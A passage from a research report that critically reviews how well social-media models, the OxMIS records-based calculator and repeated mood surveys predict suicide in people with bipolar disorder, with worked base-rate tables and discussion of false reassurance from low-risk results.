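| Flag everyone, six months | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

In each test, the models missed only one person who had attempted suicide, but they also flagged more than half of those who had not. The team tried several models and reported the best, which makes the scores look better than a single planned test would.

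There is even less evidence about deaths. Roy and colleagues applied SAIPH to the last four months of tweets by eight or nine public figures who had died by suicide (the paper gives both numbers). High scores tended to cluster about 20 days before death. The analysis had no comparison group of living public figures, so it cannot show how often the same pattern occurs in people who do not die. Public figures may also tweet with an audience in mind, or have staff who write their tweets.

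Roy and colleagues also found that SAIPH's average scores were higher in US counties with higher suicide rates. The correlations across 92 counties were 0.16 for tweets from August 2019 and 0.31 for tweets from that autumn. However, the suicide rates were for 2017, so the deaths came before the tweets. A correlation between counties also doesn't show whether people with high scores are more likely to die by suicide.

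### Scores are higher when the labels come from posts

The systematic review *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, November 2026) covered 18 studies of models that use psychological information, such as signs of depression or loneliness. It excluded conference papers, where much of this research appears.

The review's table of results gives AUCs for 11 of the 18 studies. They ranged from 0.88 to 0.995 in the four studies whose labels came from the posts or from existing collections of labelled posts, and from 0.61 to 0.87 in the seven that asked people about their own suicidality. The 0.87 comes from Kaminsky and colleagues' SAIPH test, in which few people reported serious suicidal thoughts, and the researchers advise caution about the AUCs.

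Part of the gap may come from differences in the data, since some of the highest scores used groups of equal size or specially selected posts. Labels based on posts may also make the problem easier, which would produce a gap too. When a reader judges from someone's posts that they are suicidal, a model can score well by detecting the same wording the reader relied on. It can't use this shortcut to predict a person's answers to a questionnaire.

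García-Martínez and colleagues judged 13 of the 18 studies to be at high risk of bias and the other five at unclear risk. They drafted these ratings with help from ChatGPT, but human reviewers made the final decisions. Common problems were small or unbalanced samples, too little separation between training and testing, and little attention to calibration. Two studies had only 52 participants, and one of them tested its model on the same people used to build it. Most of the others used cross-validation or held back part of a single dataset. The review's table describes only Kaminsky and colleagues' study as an external validation.

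### What this means for bipolar disorder

A search in December 2026 found no study that linked the posts of people with clinically assessed bipolar disorder to later suicide attempts or deaths. The closest study, by Moon and colleagues, used Google searches rather than posts, and only 5 of its 43 patients had bipolar disorder. In 2022, Harvey and colleagues listed early detection of suicide risk in this group as a subject for future research.

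Large groups of patients with recorded outcomes exist. Tidemalm, Haglund and colleagues (2014), in *Attempted Suicide in Bipolar Disorder*, followed 6,086 patients in a Swedish register and recorded fatal and non-fatal attempts. They used clinical predictors, such as recent episodes and earlier attempts. In principle, researchers could ask patients in a register like this to donate their posts.

Research on other groups makes it plausible that posts contain some information about suicidality in bipolar disorder. The best evidence comes from Ophir and colleagues, who measured suicidality separately from the posts and still found a moderate association. But their result doesn't justify expecting the same AUC in bipolar disorder. Their model identified people with suicidal thoughts in a broad group of adults, where general signs of distress are useful. Most people with bipolar disorder have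 been depressed at some point, so these signs may be less useful for distinguishing those in danger from the rest. However, because mood changes so much between episodes, a model might be better at comparing people with their own past than with each other.

Mania could also cause errors in a model built for other groups. SAIPH scores tweets for depression, anxiety and insomnia, among other things, but not for mania. It might score a person who barely sleeps because of mania as having insomnia, and it has no direct way to detect a mixed state.

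How much people post may also change with their mood. The review *I tweet, therefore I am* found only three studies of social media use in bipolar disorder. One linked manic symptoms to greater use of Facebook, while another found that patients had fewer Facebook contacts than people without the disorder and were less familiar with social networks. If patients post more when manic and less when depressed, a tool like SAIPH, which works better for people who post often, would have the least data during depression, when much of the suicide risk occurs.

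## How well do medical records and patients' own reports predict suicide?

A tool based on posts would have to add something to what clinicians already know or could find out by asking. For people with severe mental illness, the best-tested tool based on medical records is the Oxford Mental Illness and Suicide tool (OxMIS), a free online calculator that estimates the risk of suicide in the next 12 months. It ranks patients by risk moderately well, and its predicted probabilities are close to the observed rates. Nobody has shown this for a tool based on posts. Yet about 98% of the patients OxMIS classifies as higher risk don't die by suicide within the year, and researchers disagree about whether such tools are accurate enough to use.

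### How OxMIS works

Researchers built OxMIS from Swedish national registers, which link people's hospital care to their prescriptions, education, convictions and causes of death. They identified 75,158 people aged 15 to 65 with bipolar disorder or a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder. For each person, they picked one hospital stay or outpatient visit at random and checked whether the person died by suicide in the following year. They fitted a logistic regression to data from 58,771 of these people, 494 of whom had died by suicide. They kept the other 16,387, who lived in different regions, for testing.

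The model uses 17 predictors:

- sex, age, education and whether the person receives welfare benefits;
- past self-harm, a conviction for violent crime, an alcohol use disorder and a drug use disorder;
- a parent's suicide, psychiatric hospital stay or substance use disorder;
- recent treatment with antidepressants, recent treatment with antipsychotics, being in hospital at the time of assessment, a stay of more than seven days, more than seven earlier episodes of care and, only for people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, depression.

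Each predictor multiplies the odds of suicide by a fixed amount. Being in hospital multiplies them by 2.95, past self-harm by 2.55 and being male by 1.92. If a patient's other answers give a risk of 0.5%, being in hospital and having self-harmed before raise it to about 3.6%.

These multipliers do not show what causes suicide. Recent treatment with antidepressants or antipsychotics raises the score, probably because clinicians prescribe these drugs to more severely ill people. Randomised trials have not shown that either type of drug increases suicide risk.

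### The test in Finland

In the Swedish test regions, OxMIS had an AUC of 0.71. This was a fairly easy test because the data came from the same registers and health system as the data used to build the model. Researchers ran a harder test by applying the finished model to 137,112 people diagnosed in Finland between 1996 and 2017, 26% of whom had bipolar disorder. Within a year of a randomly chosen episode of care, 1,475 (1.1%) had died by suicide. The AUC in this group was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.71).

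Some models based on social media posts have higher AUCs, but they predict later posts or answers to a questionnaire. A lower AUC for predicting deaths by suicide, from a test in another country, is stronger evidence that a model can predict suicide.

OxMIS was also well calibrated for most people. Predicted and observed risks differed by 0.2 percentage points on average, though that is about a fifth of the group's average risk. The large errors were among the 1,780 people with predicted risks above 5%, where the predictions were too high by as much as 11.4 percentage points. The online calculator therefore caps its predictions at 5%. The cap reduced the largest error in Finland to 0.5 percentage points, but it also prevents the calculator from distinguishing between patients with predicted risks above 5%.

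The researchers also tested a cut-off of 1%, which they had chosen in advance. The published rates imply approximately these counts:

| Predicted risk | Died by suicide within a year | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 867 | 40,284 | 41,151 |
| Below the cut-off | 608 | 95,353 | 95,961 |
| Total | 1,475 | 135,637 | 137,112 |

OxMIS had a sensitivity of 58.8%, so it missed 41% of the patients who died by suicide. Its specificity was 70.3%, and it flagged 30% of all patients. The positive predictive value was 2.1%, meaning that about one in 47 flagged people died by suicide within the year, more than three times the rate among unflagged people. The negative predictive value was 99.4%, compared with 98.9% if everyone had been called low risk.

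After similar results in Sweden, the developers removed the high-risk and low-risk categories from the calculator. They recommend using the probability alongside a clinical assessment of the patient's needs.

### What OxMIS leaves out

The main results combine bipolar disorder with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, and people with both diagnoses were counted only in the schizophrenia-spectrum group. The AUC for bipolar disorder alone could therefore be higher or lower than 0.70. In Sweden, diagnosis made no significant difference to risk once the model adjusted for the other predictors. But that finding concerns average risk, and a model can predict average risk accurately while ranking individuals poorly.

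The calculator also has no question about current mood for people with bipolar disorder, because its one item on depression applies only to schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. A patient could move from a stable period into a mixed state, when suicide attempts are far more frequent, and their OxMIS score would not change unless they went into hospital or started a new drug. The developers expected clinicians to use the tool only once for each person. It therefore helps to identify who is at risk over a year but gives little indication of when. Information from posts might be most useful for judging that timing.

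OxMIS's predictions also apply to people in specialist care, so they might greatly overestimate the risk of someone who has not seen a psychiatrist for years. The Finnish rate of 1.1% in a year is more than six times the annual rate that Lin and colleagues found among people with bipolar disorder in Taiwan. The Finnish study started each person's follow-up at an episode of care, included people with schizophrenia and counted deaths of undetermined intent as suicides, all of which could raise the rate.

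### Would OxMIS improve care?

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, looked for external validations of OxMIS up to October 2024 and found only the Swedish and Finnish ones. Both measured how well the tool predicts suicide, not whether patients do better when clinicians use it.

The main argument for using OxMIS in clinics comes from an economic model. In *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness*, Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues (2022) estimated that assessment and any extra care would cost the English health service £463 per patient with OxMIS and £1,062 without it.

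Almost all of this saving follows from two assumptions. Botchway and colleagues assumed that clinicians working without the tool would put half of their patients on a high-risk care plan, at £1,615 each, and that OxMIS would put only a quarter on one, which saves about £404 per patient. They also assumed that an OxMIS assessment costs £57 and a clinical one £253, which saves another £196. This comparison treats OxMIS as a replacement for clinical assessment, but its developers intend it as a supplement. When the researchers modelled its use after a clinical assessment, the saving was smaller.

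The model also gives little reason to expect fewer deaths with OxMIS. It assumes that high-risk care reduces suicide risk by 10%, and estimates that this care would prevent about four deaths per 10,000 patients with or without OxMIS. The small estimated gain in quality of life comes mostly from exposing fewer people to the side effects of treatment.

The case for OxMIS would be stronger if clinicians' own judgement were clearly worse. Botchway and colleagues cite a UK survey in which health professionals had rated about nine in ten of the people who later died by suicide as at low or no immediate risk. Clinicians therefore often fail to foresee suicide, but we can't tell from this survey whether OxMIS does better. To know how well clinicians rank patients, we would also need their ratings of patients who survived. The survey also covers immediate risk, while OxMIS predicts risk over a year.

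### Why two reviews disagree

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (September 2025), Spittal, Guo and colleagues concluded that machine learning is too inaccurate to screen patients for suicide risk or to decide who gets treatment. In the same year, Seyedsalehi and colleagues concluded that five models predict well in new groups of people and that the evidence does not justify pessimism about prediction. Two members of their team, Seena Fazel and Thomas Fanshawe, had helped build OxMIS, one of the five models.

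The reviews covered different research:

| | Spittal and colleagues | Seyedsalehi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Machine learning | Any statistical model with several predictors |
| Outcomes | Suicide and hospital-treated self-harm, but not self-reported outcomes | Suicide and self-harm, including some self-reported outcomes |
| Results required | Counts of correct and incorrect predictions at a cut-off | No such counts required |
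| End of search | April 2025 | November 2021 for new models, October 2024 for external validations |
| Material included | 53 studies | 91 articles, with 167 models and 29 external validations |
| Method | Pooled the results | Described the models without pooling |

Spittal and colleagues separated cohort studies, which follow a whole group, from case-control studies, which select people with and without the outcome. Case-control studies often use equal numbers of each and tend to make a model look more accurate than it would be in practice.

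| Outcome and type of study | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The predictive values assume that 0.7% of people die by suicide in a year, 2.1% harm themselves and 1.6% do one or the other. (The review also gives a negative predictive value of 96% for self-harm in cohort studies. This must be an error, since calling everyone low risk would be right 97.9% of the time. The pooled sensitivity and specificity imply a value of nearly 99%.)

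The pooled AUC for suicide is 0.69, almost the same as the 0.70 for OxMIS in Finland. The reviews therefore disagree more about what the models' accuracy can be used for than about how accurate they are.

Spittal and colleagues examine whether a high-risk result is right often enough to act on. They use the positive likelihood ratio, which is how much a high-risk result multiplies the odds of the outcome. It equals sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity). Their pooled results are close to a ratio of 10. About 0.5% of people who have left a psychiatric hospital die by suicide within a year. With a ratio of 10, 4.8% of those classed as high-risk would do so, which is the positive predictive value. In the general population, the positive predictive value would be 0.1%. They think a model would be useful only if the ratio were much higher and the outcome more common, such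 as a ratio of 50 where at least 6.5% of people have the outcome in a year. They consider this unlikely in practice, especially because the most useful forecasts cover days or weeks, when fewer people have the outcome.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues look instead at whether a model ranks people well by risk and gives accurate probabilities. They point out that the models' AUCs are similar to those of models in heart and lung medicine. A clinician could consider an accurate probability along with everything else they know about a patient, without sorting patients into two groups.

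Part of Spittal and colleagues' argument depends on their choice of cut-off. When a study reported several cut-offs, they used the one that flagged the top 5% of people, which limits how many cases a model can find. A lower cut-off finds more cases but produces more false alarms. At its 1% cut-off, OxMIS found 59% of the people who died by suicide, with a likelihood ratio of only about 2. No cut-off avoids this trade-off, so their objection to using these models to decide who gets care is convincing.

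The ranking may still be useful despite these figures. In one study that Spittal and colleagues cite, of people who had seen a mental health specialist, the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides in the next 90 days. Whether a positive predictive value of 6% is too low also depends on what the prediction is used for. A value that low would be a poor reason to admit someone to hospital but might justify a phone call. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which follow-up contact was worth its cost even if the model identified only 17% of cases, but they object that the people it missed might also have benefited.

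The more optimistic review also has weak points. Its five successful models are OxMIS and a group known as the Simon models, which predict suicide attempts and deaths in the 90 days after a medical visit. In an external validation, the Simon models for deaths overestimated the risk two- to fourfold for patients with the top 0.5% of scores, the ones clinicians would be most likely to act on. Researchers had assessed the clinical usefulness of only seven of the 167 models during development, and those seven included none of the five successful models.

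Both teams had concerns about bias in most of the studies they reviewed. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of their 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every development study and 27 of the 29 external validations at high risk of bias; the other two validations were tests of OxMIS. Only 14 of the 167 models had been externally validated, and developers had checked the calibration of only 15.

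The two reviews' conclusions conflict less than they seem to. OxMIS gives reasonably accurate probabilities, which clinicians could use when talking with patients, but neither review provides evidence that clinicians should use a score to decide who gets help.

### The advice on people who have self-harmed

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, advises against using prediction models to estimate whether someone who has self-harmed will do so again. According to Spittal and colleagues, NICE recommends that a mental health professional instead work with the patient to understand why they self-harmed, what they need and what care would help. NHS England's newer guidance on suicide prevention also advises against using current prediction tools.

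Seyedsalehi and colleagues reply that the evidence review behind NICE's advice included only two studies. They also repeat other researchers' argument that services cannot give every patient every treatment, so someone has to judge who is at greatest risk, and that without a model this judgement is subjective.

The first objection is much weaker now that Spittal and colleagues have examined 53 studies and found no reason to change the advice. The second is harder to dismiss. Spittal and colleagues note that several treatments reduce repeated self-harm without ranking patients first, including cognitive behavioural therapy, brief follow-up contact and safety planning, in which a patient and clinician agree on what to do in a crisis. Services can skip the ranking for treatments they can offer to everyone, but when places are limited, as with intensive case management, someone still has to choose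 who gets them. Assessing patients' needs is one way to do so.

NICE's advice is about people who have self-harmed, and many people with bipolar disorder have not. Botchway and colleagues report that English guidelines for people with severe mental illness call for a full assessment of needs, risks and protective factors, but don't recommend a particular tool.

Spittal and colleagues point out that American bodies differ on whether to screen patients for suicide risk. The US Preventive Services Task Force does not advise primary care services to do so, while the Joint Commission, which accredits health services, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. The Joint Commission's position does not conflict with NICE's, because asking patients about their current thoughts does not require predicting what they will do.

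### Models for bipolar disorder alone

Studies of models built only for people with bipolar disorder have been much smaller. *Improving prediction of 12-months suicidal attempts in bipolar disorder* (Pigoni, Delvecchio and colleagues, 2024) followed 163 patients for a year, during which about 16 (9.8%) attempted suicide. A model using 56 facts from their health records had an AUC of 0.71. Adding information from visits one, three and six months later, such as changes in treatment and new hospital admissions, raised the AUC to 0.78.

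Newer information would plausibly help, since risk in bipolar disorder changes quickly. But with about 16 attempts, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.71 would run from roughly 0.56 to 0.86, so the improvement might be partly or wholly due to chance. The later visits also fell within the year the model was meant to forecast, so some of the attempts had probably already happened by the six-month visit. Pigoni and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out any admission or emergency visit linked to an attempt, but an attempt could still have led to a change in treatment. A fairer test would start the forecast at the six-month visit and count only attempts after it.

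A more recent result looks far better but is not a forecast. In Luo, Lin and colleagues' *Construction and Verification of a Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Ideation* (2026), a model identified which of 292 patients in China had reported suicidal thoughts in the past week, with an AUC of 0.915. The researchers measured the predictors, such as quality of life and cognitive functioning, in the same assessment. The model's results could therefore reflect the effects of a patient's current state, including any reduction in quality of life caused by the suicidal thoughts themselves.

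Luo and colleagues also excluded people in severe episodes of depression or mania, and tested the model on only 88 people. They report a balanced accuracy of 0.818, but balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and their reported values for those average 0.862.

### Asking people several times a day

Medical records rarely show how someone feels in a given week. Researchers can find out by sending short surveys to people's phones, a method called ecological momentary assessment. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* describes a study in which young adults from sexual and gender minorities answered surveys twice a day for 25 days. A model using their daily moods and stressful events predicted suicidal thoughts in the short term with an AUC of about 0.80, better than a model using only information from the start of the study.

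The psychologist Matthew Nock and his team at Harvard have applied this method to suicide attempts. Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026) describes their study of more than 600 adults and adolescents at high risk. The adults had received psychiatric treatment in an emergency department, and the adolescents, aged 12 to 19, had been hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

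After discharge, participants received up to six surveys a day for three months, then one a day for another three. Each survey had 20 questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Three were about suicidal urges, intent and the ability to resist the urges, and the others were about feelings such as agitation, hopelessness and isolation. The researchers also recorded how long people took to start and finish each survey. Their model predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they occurred. It also predicted 87% of a wider group of events that included hospital stays to prevent an attempt.

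These are figures for sensitivity, and the article gives no false-alarm rate. A rule that raised an alarm for everyone every week would catch 100% of attempts. Suppose that 0.5% of people attempt suicide in a given week. That is close to the weekly rate of self-harm in the first month after psychiatric discharge, according to figures that Spittal and colleagues cite. If a model caught 75% of the attempts, the value of its alarms would depend on its specificity:

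| Specificity | False alarms per 10,000 person-weeks | Share of alarms followed by an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,990 | 2% |
| 90% | 995 | 4% |
| 95% | 498 | 7% |
| 99% | 100 | 27% |

At 80% specificity, the model would raise a false alarm for each person about every five weeks, while at 99% it would be far more accurate than anything in Spittal and colleagues' pooled results. Without the false-alarm rate, readers cannot tell which figure is closer to the model's actual specificity.

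The team also had a system for intervening when someone reported a strong intention to act. If it prevented some attempts, correct warnings would look like false alarms, so even a published false-alarm rate could be too high.

In an earlier pilot study, the same group surveyed 83 adults four to six times a day during a psychiatric hospital stay and asked about suicide attempts two and four weeks after discharge. MGH Psychiatry News' *Using Real-Time Monitoring of Suicidal Thinking to Predict Suicidal Behavior* reports a positive predictive value of 0.39 for a model based on changes in suicidal thoughts, so about two in five of the people it flagged attempted suicide and the rest were false alarms. This is promising, but a month's follow-up of 83 people can include only a small number of attempts. The forecast also covered a whole month, and the base rate would be much lower for a model that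 had to predict the right week.

Neither study selected people for bipolar disorder. In the larger one, agitation was a much stronger sign of a coming attempt than depression, and each extra point on the agitation scale raised the likelihood of an attempt by 11%. If the effect multiplies from point to point, someone at 10 would be almost three times as likely to attempt suicide as someone at 0. This result is relevant to bipolar disorder because agitation combined with despair is typical of mixed states, when people with the disorder attempt suicide most often. Macellaro and colleagues found that only the severity of depression predicted suicidal thoughts in bipolar disorder, but suicidal thoughts and attempts may have different causes.

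Regularly asking people with bipolar disorder about their mood has clear advantages over reading their posts. Everyone answers the same questions, so a researcher can compare a person's agitation this week with last week's without interpreting a joke or a lyric. The researcher also knows when a person has skipped a survey, whereas a Reddit user who posts nothing may simply have had nothing to say.

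Repeated surveys take effort to answer. According to Harvard FAS, nearly 500 people completed at least one full survey and answered about 77,000 in total, or roughly 155 each out of a possible 640. People may also stop answering when they most need help. The adolescents in Treves and colleagues' study left surveys unanswered on most days before they went into hospital. Text that people write anyway could help fill these gaps, but public posts have gaps too. In MacAvaney and colleagues' data, most of the people with a dated suicide attempt had not tweeted publicly in the month before it.

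## What would a low-risk or high-risk result mean for a patient?

Suppose a clinic used a tool to rate each patient with bipolar disorder as high-risk or low-risk for suicide in the next year. If it were as accurate as the best-tested tool based on medical records, a high-risk result would roughly double a patient's estimated risk and a low-risk result would cut it by about two-fifths. Almost everyone rated high-risk would survive the year, and two in five suicides would be among people rated low-risk.

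### Deaths by suicide over one year

Researchers have not tested a model based on the posts of people with bipolar disorder against suicide attempts or deaths, so this example uses the accuracy of the OxMIS tool. *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* (Sariaslan, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2023) reports a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 70% for OxMIS, at a cut-off used for research and not recommended for clinics. A tool based on posts could be more or less accurate.

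If 200 of 100,000 patients die by suicide in a year, the tool would flag 59% of those 200 and 30% of the other 99,800. The death rate in this example is a little above the 165 per 100,000 that Lin and colleagues found in Taiwan.

| | Die by suicide | Do not | Total | Risk in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 118 | 29,940 | 30,058 | 0.39% (1 in 255) |
| Rated low-risk | 82 | 69,860 | 69,942 | 0.12% (1 in 853) |
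| All patients | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 | 0.20% (1 in 500) |

For each flagged person who dies, about 254 flagged people survive. The survivors all count as false alarms in this calculation, although some may have been in real danger, and some may have survived because they got help.

Patients rated low-risk are at low risk only compared with other patients. The review *Bipolar depression* gives an average suicide rate of 15.4 per 100,000 people a year across countries. The people rated low-risk in this example die by suicide at more than seven times that rate.

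The meaning of a result also depends on how common suicide is among a clinic's patients. In *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026) followed 61,684 people with bipolar disorder in Swedish specialist care. About 0.6% died by suicide within a year of a hospital stay or outpatient visit. With that base rate and the same accuracy, people rated low-risk would have a risk of 0.35%, which is higher than the average risk of all patients in the main example.

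A high-risk result multiplies a patient's estimated odds by about 2 (59% divided by 30%), and a low-risk result multiplies them by about 0.59 (41% divided by 70%). If a clinician had good reason to put a patient's risk at 2%, a low-risk result would lower it to about 1.2%, which is still three times the average risk of the people the tool flags. This calculation assumes that the tool uses information the clinician did not. If both used the same facts, the result should change the estimate less.

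### Suicide attempts over one month

Lee and colleagues forecast one month ahead, so a clinic might want a monthly result. Suicide attempts are more common than deaths, but few patients make one in any given month. *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* reports 5.6 attempts that led to a hospital stay and 13.9 that did not per 1,000 person-years among patients with bipolar disorder in two large American health plans. Together, that is about 160 attempts a month per 100,000 patients. Marangell and Bauer found a roughly similar rate in *Prospective Predictors of Suicide and Suicide Attempts in 1,556 Patients*, where 50 people attempted suicide in up to two years. Finnish researchers who followed patients more closely found a rate equivalent to about 1,000 attempts a month per 100,000 patients.

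The table uses both rates and assumes each attempt was by a different person. Its accuracy figures come from a different tool, OxMIS, and are for deaths over a year rather than attempts.

| Attempts in the month | Rated high-risk: attempts | Rated low-risk: attempts | Negative predictive value | The same value if everyone is rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 94 of 30,046 (1 in 320) | 66 of 69,954 (1 in 1,060) | 99.91% | 99.84% |
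| 1,000 | 590 of 30,290 (1 in 51) | 410 of 69,710 (1 in 170) | 99.41% | 99.00% |

The tool would flag about 30,000 people every month, so the average patient would get between three and four high-risk results a year.

The negative predictive value of 99.91% is high almost entirely because attempts are rare. Calling everyone low-risk would be right 99.84% of the time. In the one-year example, a tool with the same specificity that flagged none of the 200 people who died would still have a negative predictive value of 99.71%. A developer could therefore advertise a value above 99% for a tool that was worse than useless. It is more informative to ask how far a low-risk result reduces the starting risk, and what share of the deaths or attempts occurs among people who get one.

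### How clinicians had rated patients who died

Clinicians already rate most patients who later die by suicide as low risk. The UK's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health collects data on people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Its *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026) recorded 18,602 such deaths between 2013 and 2023. At the final contact, clinicians had judged the immediate risk to be low or absent in 11,750 cases, or 81% (the percentage implies that about 14,500 cases had a recorded judgment). The proportion did not change over the period.

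Services had been in contact with 46% of the patients in the week before their death, and with 15% in the last 24 hours. In *Annual Report 2025*, Appleby, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that 53% of patients with bipolar disorder had been in contact with services in their last week, for the years 2012 to 2022. Neither report gives clinicians' risk ratings separately for patients with bipolar disorder.

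These figures leave out the patients who survived, so they do not show that software does better than clinicians. Suppose clinicians rated 95% of surviving patients as low-risk. In the one-year example, they would flag 38 of the 200 people who die and 4,990 of those who survive. One in 132 of the people they flagged would die, compared with one in 255 for the tool. But the clinicians would miss 162 deaths and the tool only 82, so neither would be plainly better.

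Some of the clinicians' judgements may also have been correct when they were made, since 31% of the patients died more than four weeks after their last contact.

The figures give one reason to want a second opinion. If the tool's errors were unrelated to the clinicians' errors, it would flag 96 of the 162 people whom clinicians had missed. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because clinicians and tools like OxMIS both rely on facts such as past self-harm. Posts might overlap less with what a clinician knows, which is a good reason to study them. But if the clinician and the tool both rated a patient as low-risk, each rating could make the other look more trustworthy than it was.

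### How a low-risk result could cause false reassurance

False reassurance means paying less attention to a person at risk because a tool rated their risk as low. Most of the ways this could happen with a tool that reads social media posts are inferred from how the models work, and researchers have not measured them.

The first danger is that a tool can rate people low-risk because they haven't posted recently. Lee and colleagues' model, for example, has no direct way to detect that someone stopped posting months ago. In the Twitter data that people donated for the 2021 CLPsych task, only 97 of 250 people with a dated suicide attempt had tweeted publicly in the six months before it. If a tool flagged 59% of those 97 and rated the other 153 low-risk by default, it would flag 57 of the 250, and its sensitivity would be 23% instead of 59%. A tool should return no result when a person has posted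 too little to assess.

Mental health services treat some missed contact as a warning sign. Of the UK patients who died by suicide between 2012 and 2022, 22% had missed their last contact with services, and services had contacted the family in only 28% of these cases. Appleby and colleagues urge services to prioritise following up such patients. A quiet Reddit account is harder to interpret than a missed appointment, because no one was expecting the person to post at a set time and most people who stop posting are probably fine.

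Other people keep posting but leave out their suicidal thoughts, or write about them only under another name, in private messages or on a different forum. A model trained on the suicidality people express in their posts learns to rate these people as low-risk, and more data of the same kind would not fix this.

A patient's risk can also change after the forecast. If someone gets a low-risk result on Monday and enters a mixed state on Thursday, the result multiplies their odds by 0.59, but the mixed state then multiplies them by roughly 120, going by the Finnish figures. Their record will still show "low" unless they have posted in the meantime and the tool has run again.

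Hospital aftercare may show the same problem. England now requires services to contact patients within 72 hours of discharge from a psychiatric ward. Among UK patients who died by suicide in the first week after leaving hospital, deaths were most frequent on days 3 and 5 in 2013–2016 and on days 4 and 6 in 2020–2023. Appleby and colleagues raise the concern that early contact has postponed some deaths rather than prevented them, and they want services to use it to anticipate any imminent deterioration. The numbers are small (20 deaths on day 4 and 19 on day 6 in the later period), so the shift could be partly due to chance. But we would expect such a shift if a reassuring contact were a poor guide to a patient's risk over the following days.

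Finally, a clinician may defer to the software. A patient might be agitated and sleepless in the consulting room while the tool, which has only last month's posts, returns a risk of 0.12%. The clinician may trust that number over their own unease because it looks more exact and would be easier to defend later. OxMIS's developers intend it only to supplement clinical judgement, but it can help patients only if it changes some decisions for the better.

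### The manic post that lowered a forecast

Lee and colleagues give an example of two overlapping sequences of posts from one Reddit user. The model gave a high weight to a manic post when it forecast lower suicidality, which the researchers take to mean that the user's mental state had improved. The forecast matched the grade of the user's later posts, so the study counted it as correct.

The interpretation is still risky, because a person who goes from depression to mania has not recovered. How risky it is depends on the type of mania and what follows it.

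Some evidence supports the model. In Macellaro and colleagues' data, the odds of suicidal thoughts were about 3 times as high in mania or hypomania without depressive symptoms as in periods without an episode, and 22 times as high in depression. On average, then, suicidal thoughts would be less likely after a switch from depression to pure mania. Tidemalm and colleagues found that a history of four or more manic episodes did not significantly raise the risk of a later suicide attempt. Over an average of 2.4 years, 5.0% of men with such a history attempted suicide, compared with 3.8% of other men. For women, the figures were 6.5% and 7.0%. However, a lifetime count of episodes is weak evidence about risk during an episode or in the weeks just after it.

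Manic patients are often depressed at the same time. Macellaro and colleagues recorded at least moderate manic symptoms at 1,025 visits, and at 585 of them (57%) the patient was also at least mildly depressed. This combination had the highest odds of suicidal thoughts in their main analysis, so a clinician has to ask whether a manic patient is also depressed.

*Mixed states vs. pure mania in the french sample* also links mixed episodes to suicide attempts. Of 766 patients with mania, 262 were in a mixed episode. In the previous 12 months, 19% of the mixed group had attempted suicide, compared with 6% of those with pure mania. The attempts came before the assessment, and the mixed group had also had more depressive episodes, so the comparison does not show that the attempts were due to the mixed state itself. In Tidemalm and colleagues' register, women with four or more mixed episodes had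 40% higher odds of a later attempt, but there was no clear effect in men.

Lee and colleagues' model might detect a mixture of moods from the words of a post, but the mood labels don't train it to do so because they allow only one mood per post.

Pure mania may not last through the forecast month either. Salmeron, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *From fire to ashes*, note that depressive states frequently follow manic episodes, and they consider the period after an episode important for monitoring. When Marangell and Bauer tested several predictors together, only a suicidal history and the percentage of days depressed in the past year remained significantly associated with suicide attempts and deaths. A week of mania hardly changes either predictor, yet Lee and colleagues observe that their model tends to focus on recent posts.

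### Could attention weights reveal a mistake?

If the model mistook a mixed state for an improvement, could clinicians tell from the attention weights that Lee and colleagues offer them?

The weights would help a little by showing a clinician which posts to reread. A clinician who saw a low-risk forecast with a manic post highlighted could reread the post, notice the despair in it and disregard the forecast, but would have to rely on their own knowledge of mixed states to catch the mistake.

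The attention weights leave out the most important part of an explanation, which is whether a post raised or lowered the forecast. They give only each post's share of the summary, and later layers of the network determine its effect. Lee and colleagues' example has this ambiguity. By their description, a manic post also received more attention in the sequence with the higher forecast, which they call a new observation that needs validation. A clinician who saw only the highlighted post could not tell whether the model had treated mania as a sign of higher or lower risk.

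They also report that, on average across the dataset, the model's weight on depressed and irritable posts increased as future suicidality rose, while its weight on anxious posts fell. These averages help a developer understand how the model generally weights posts, but they do not explain any one patient's result.

A more direct check would be to remove the manic post and run the model again. If the forecast rose, the post had been lowering it. Researchers could also add a sentence of despair to a manic post and see whether the forecast rose as it should. They could then count how often a low forecast preceded a month with suicidal posts, across all sequences with a prominent manic post. Lee and colleagues report none of these tests, nor any experiment in which clinicians used the weights to spot wrong forecasts.

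Even with better explanations, clinicians would have little reason to open the one for a low-risk result. In the one-year example, reviewing the explanation for each of the 69,942 low-risk results for five minutes would take about 5,800 hours, and only 82 of those results would belong to people who go on to die by suicide.

### When imperfect flags can still direct care

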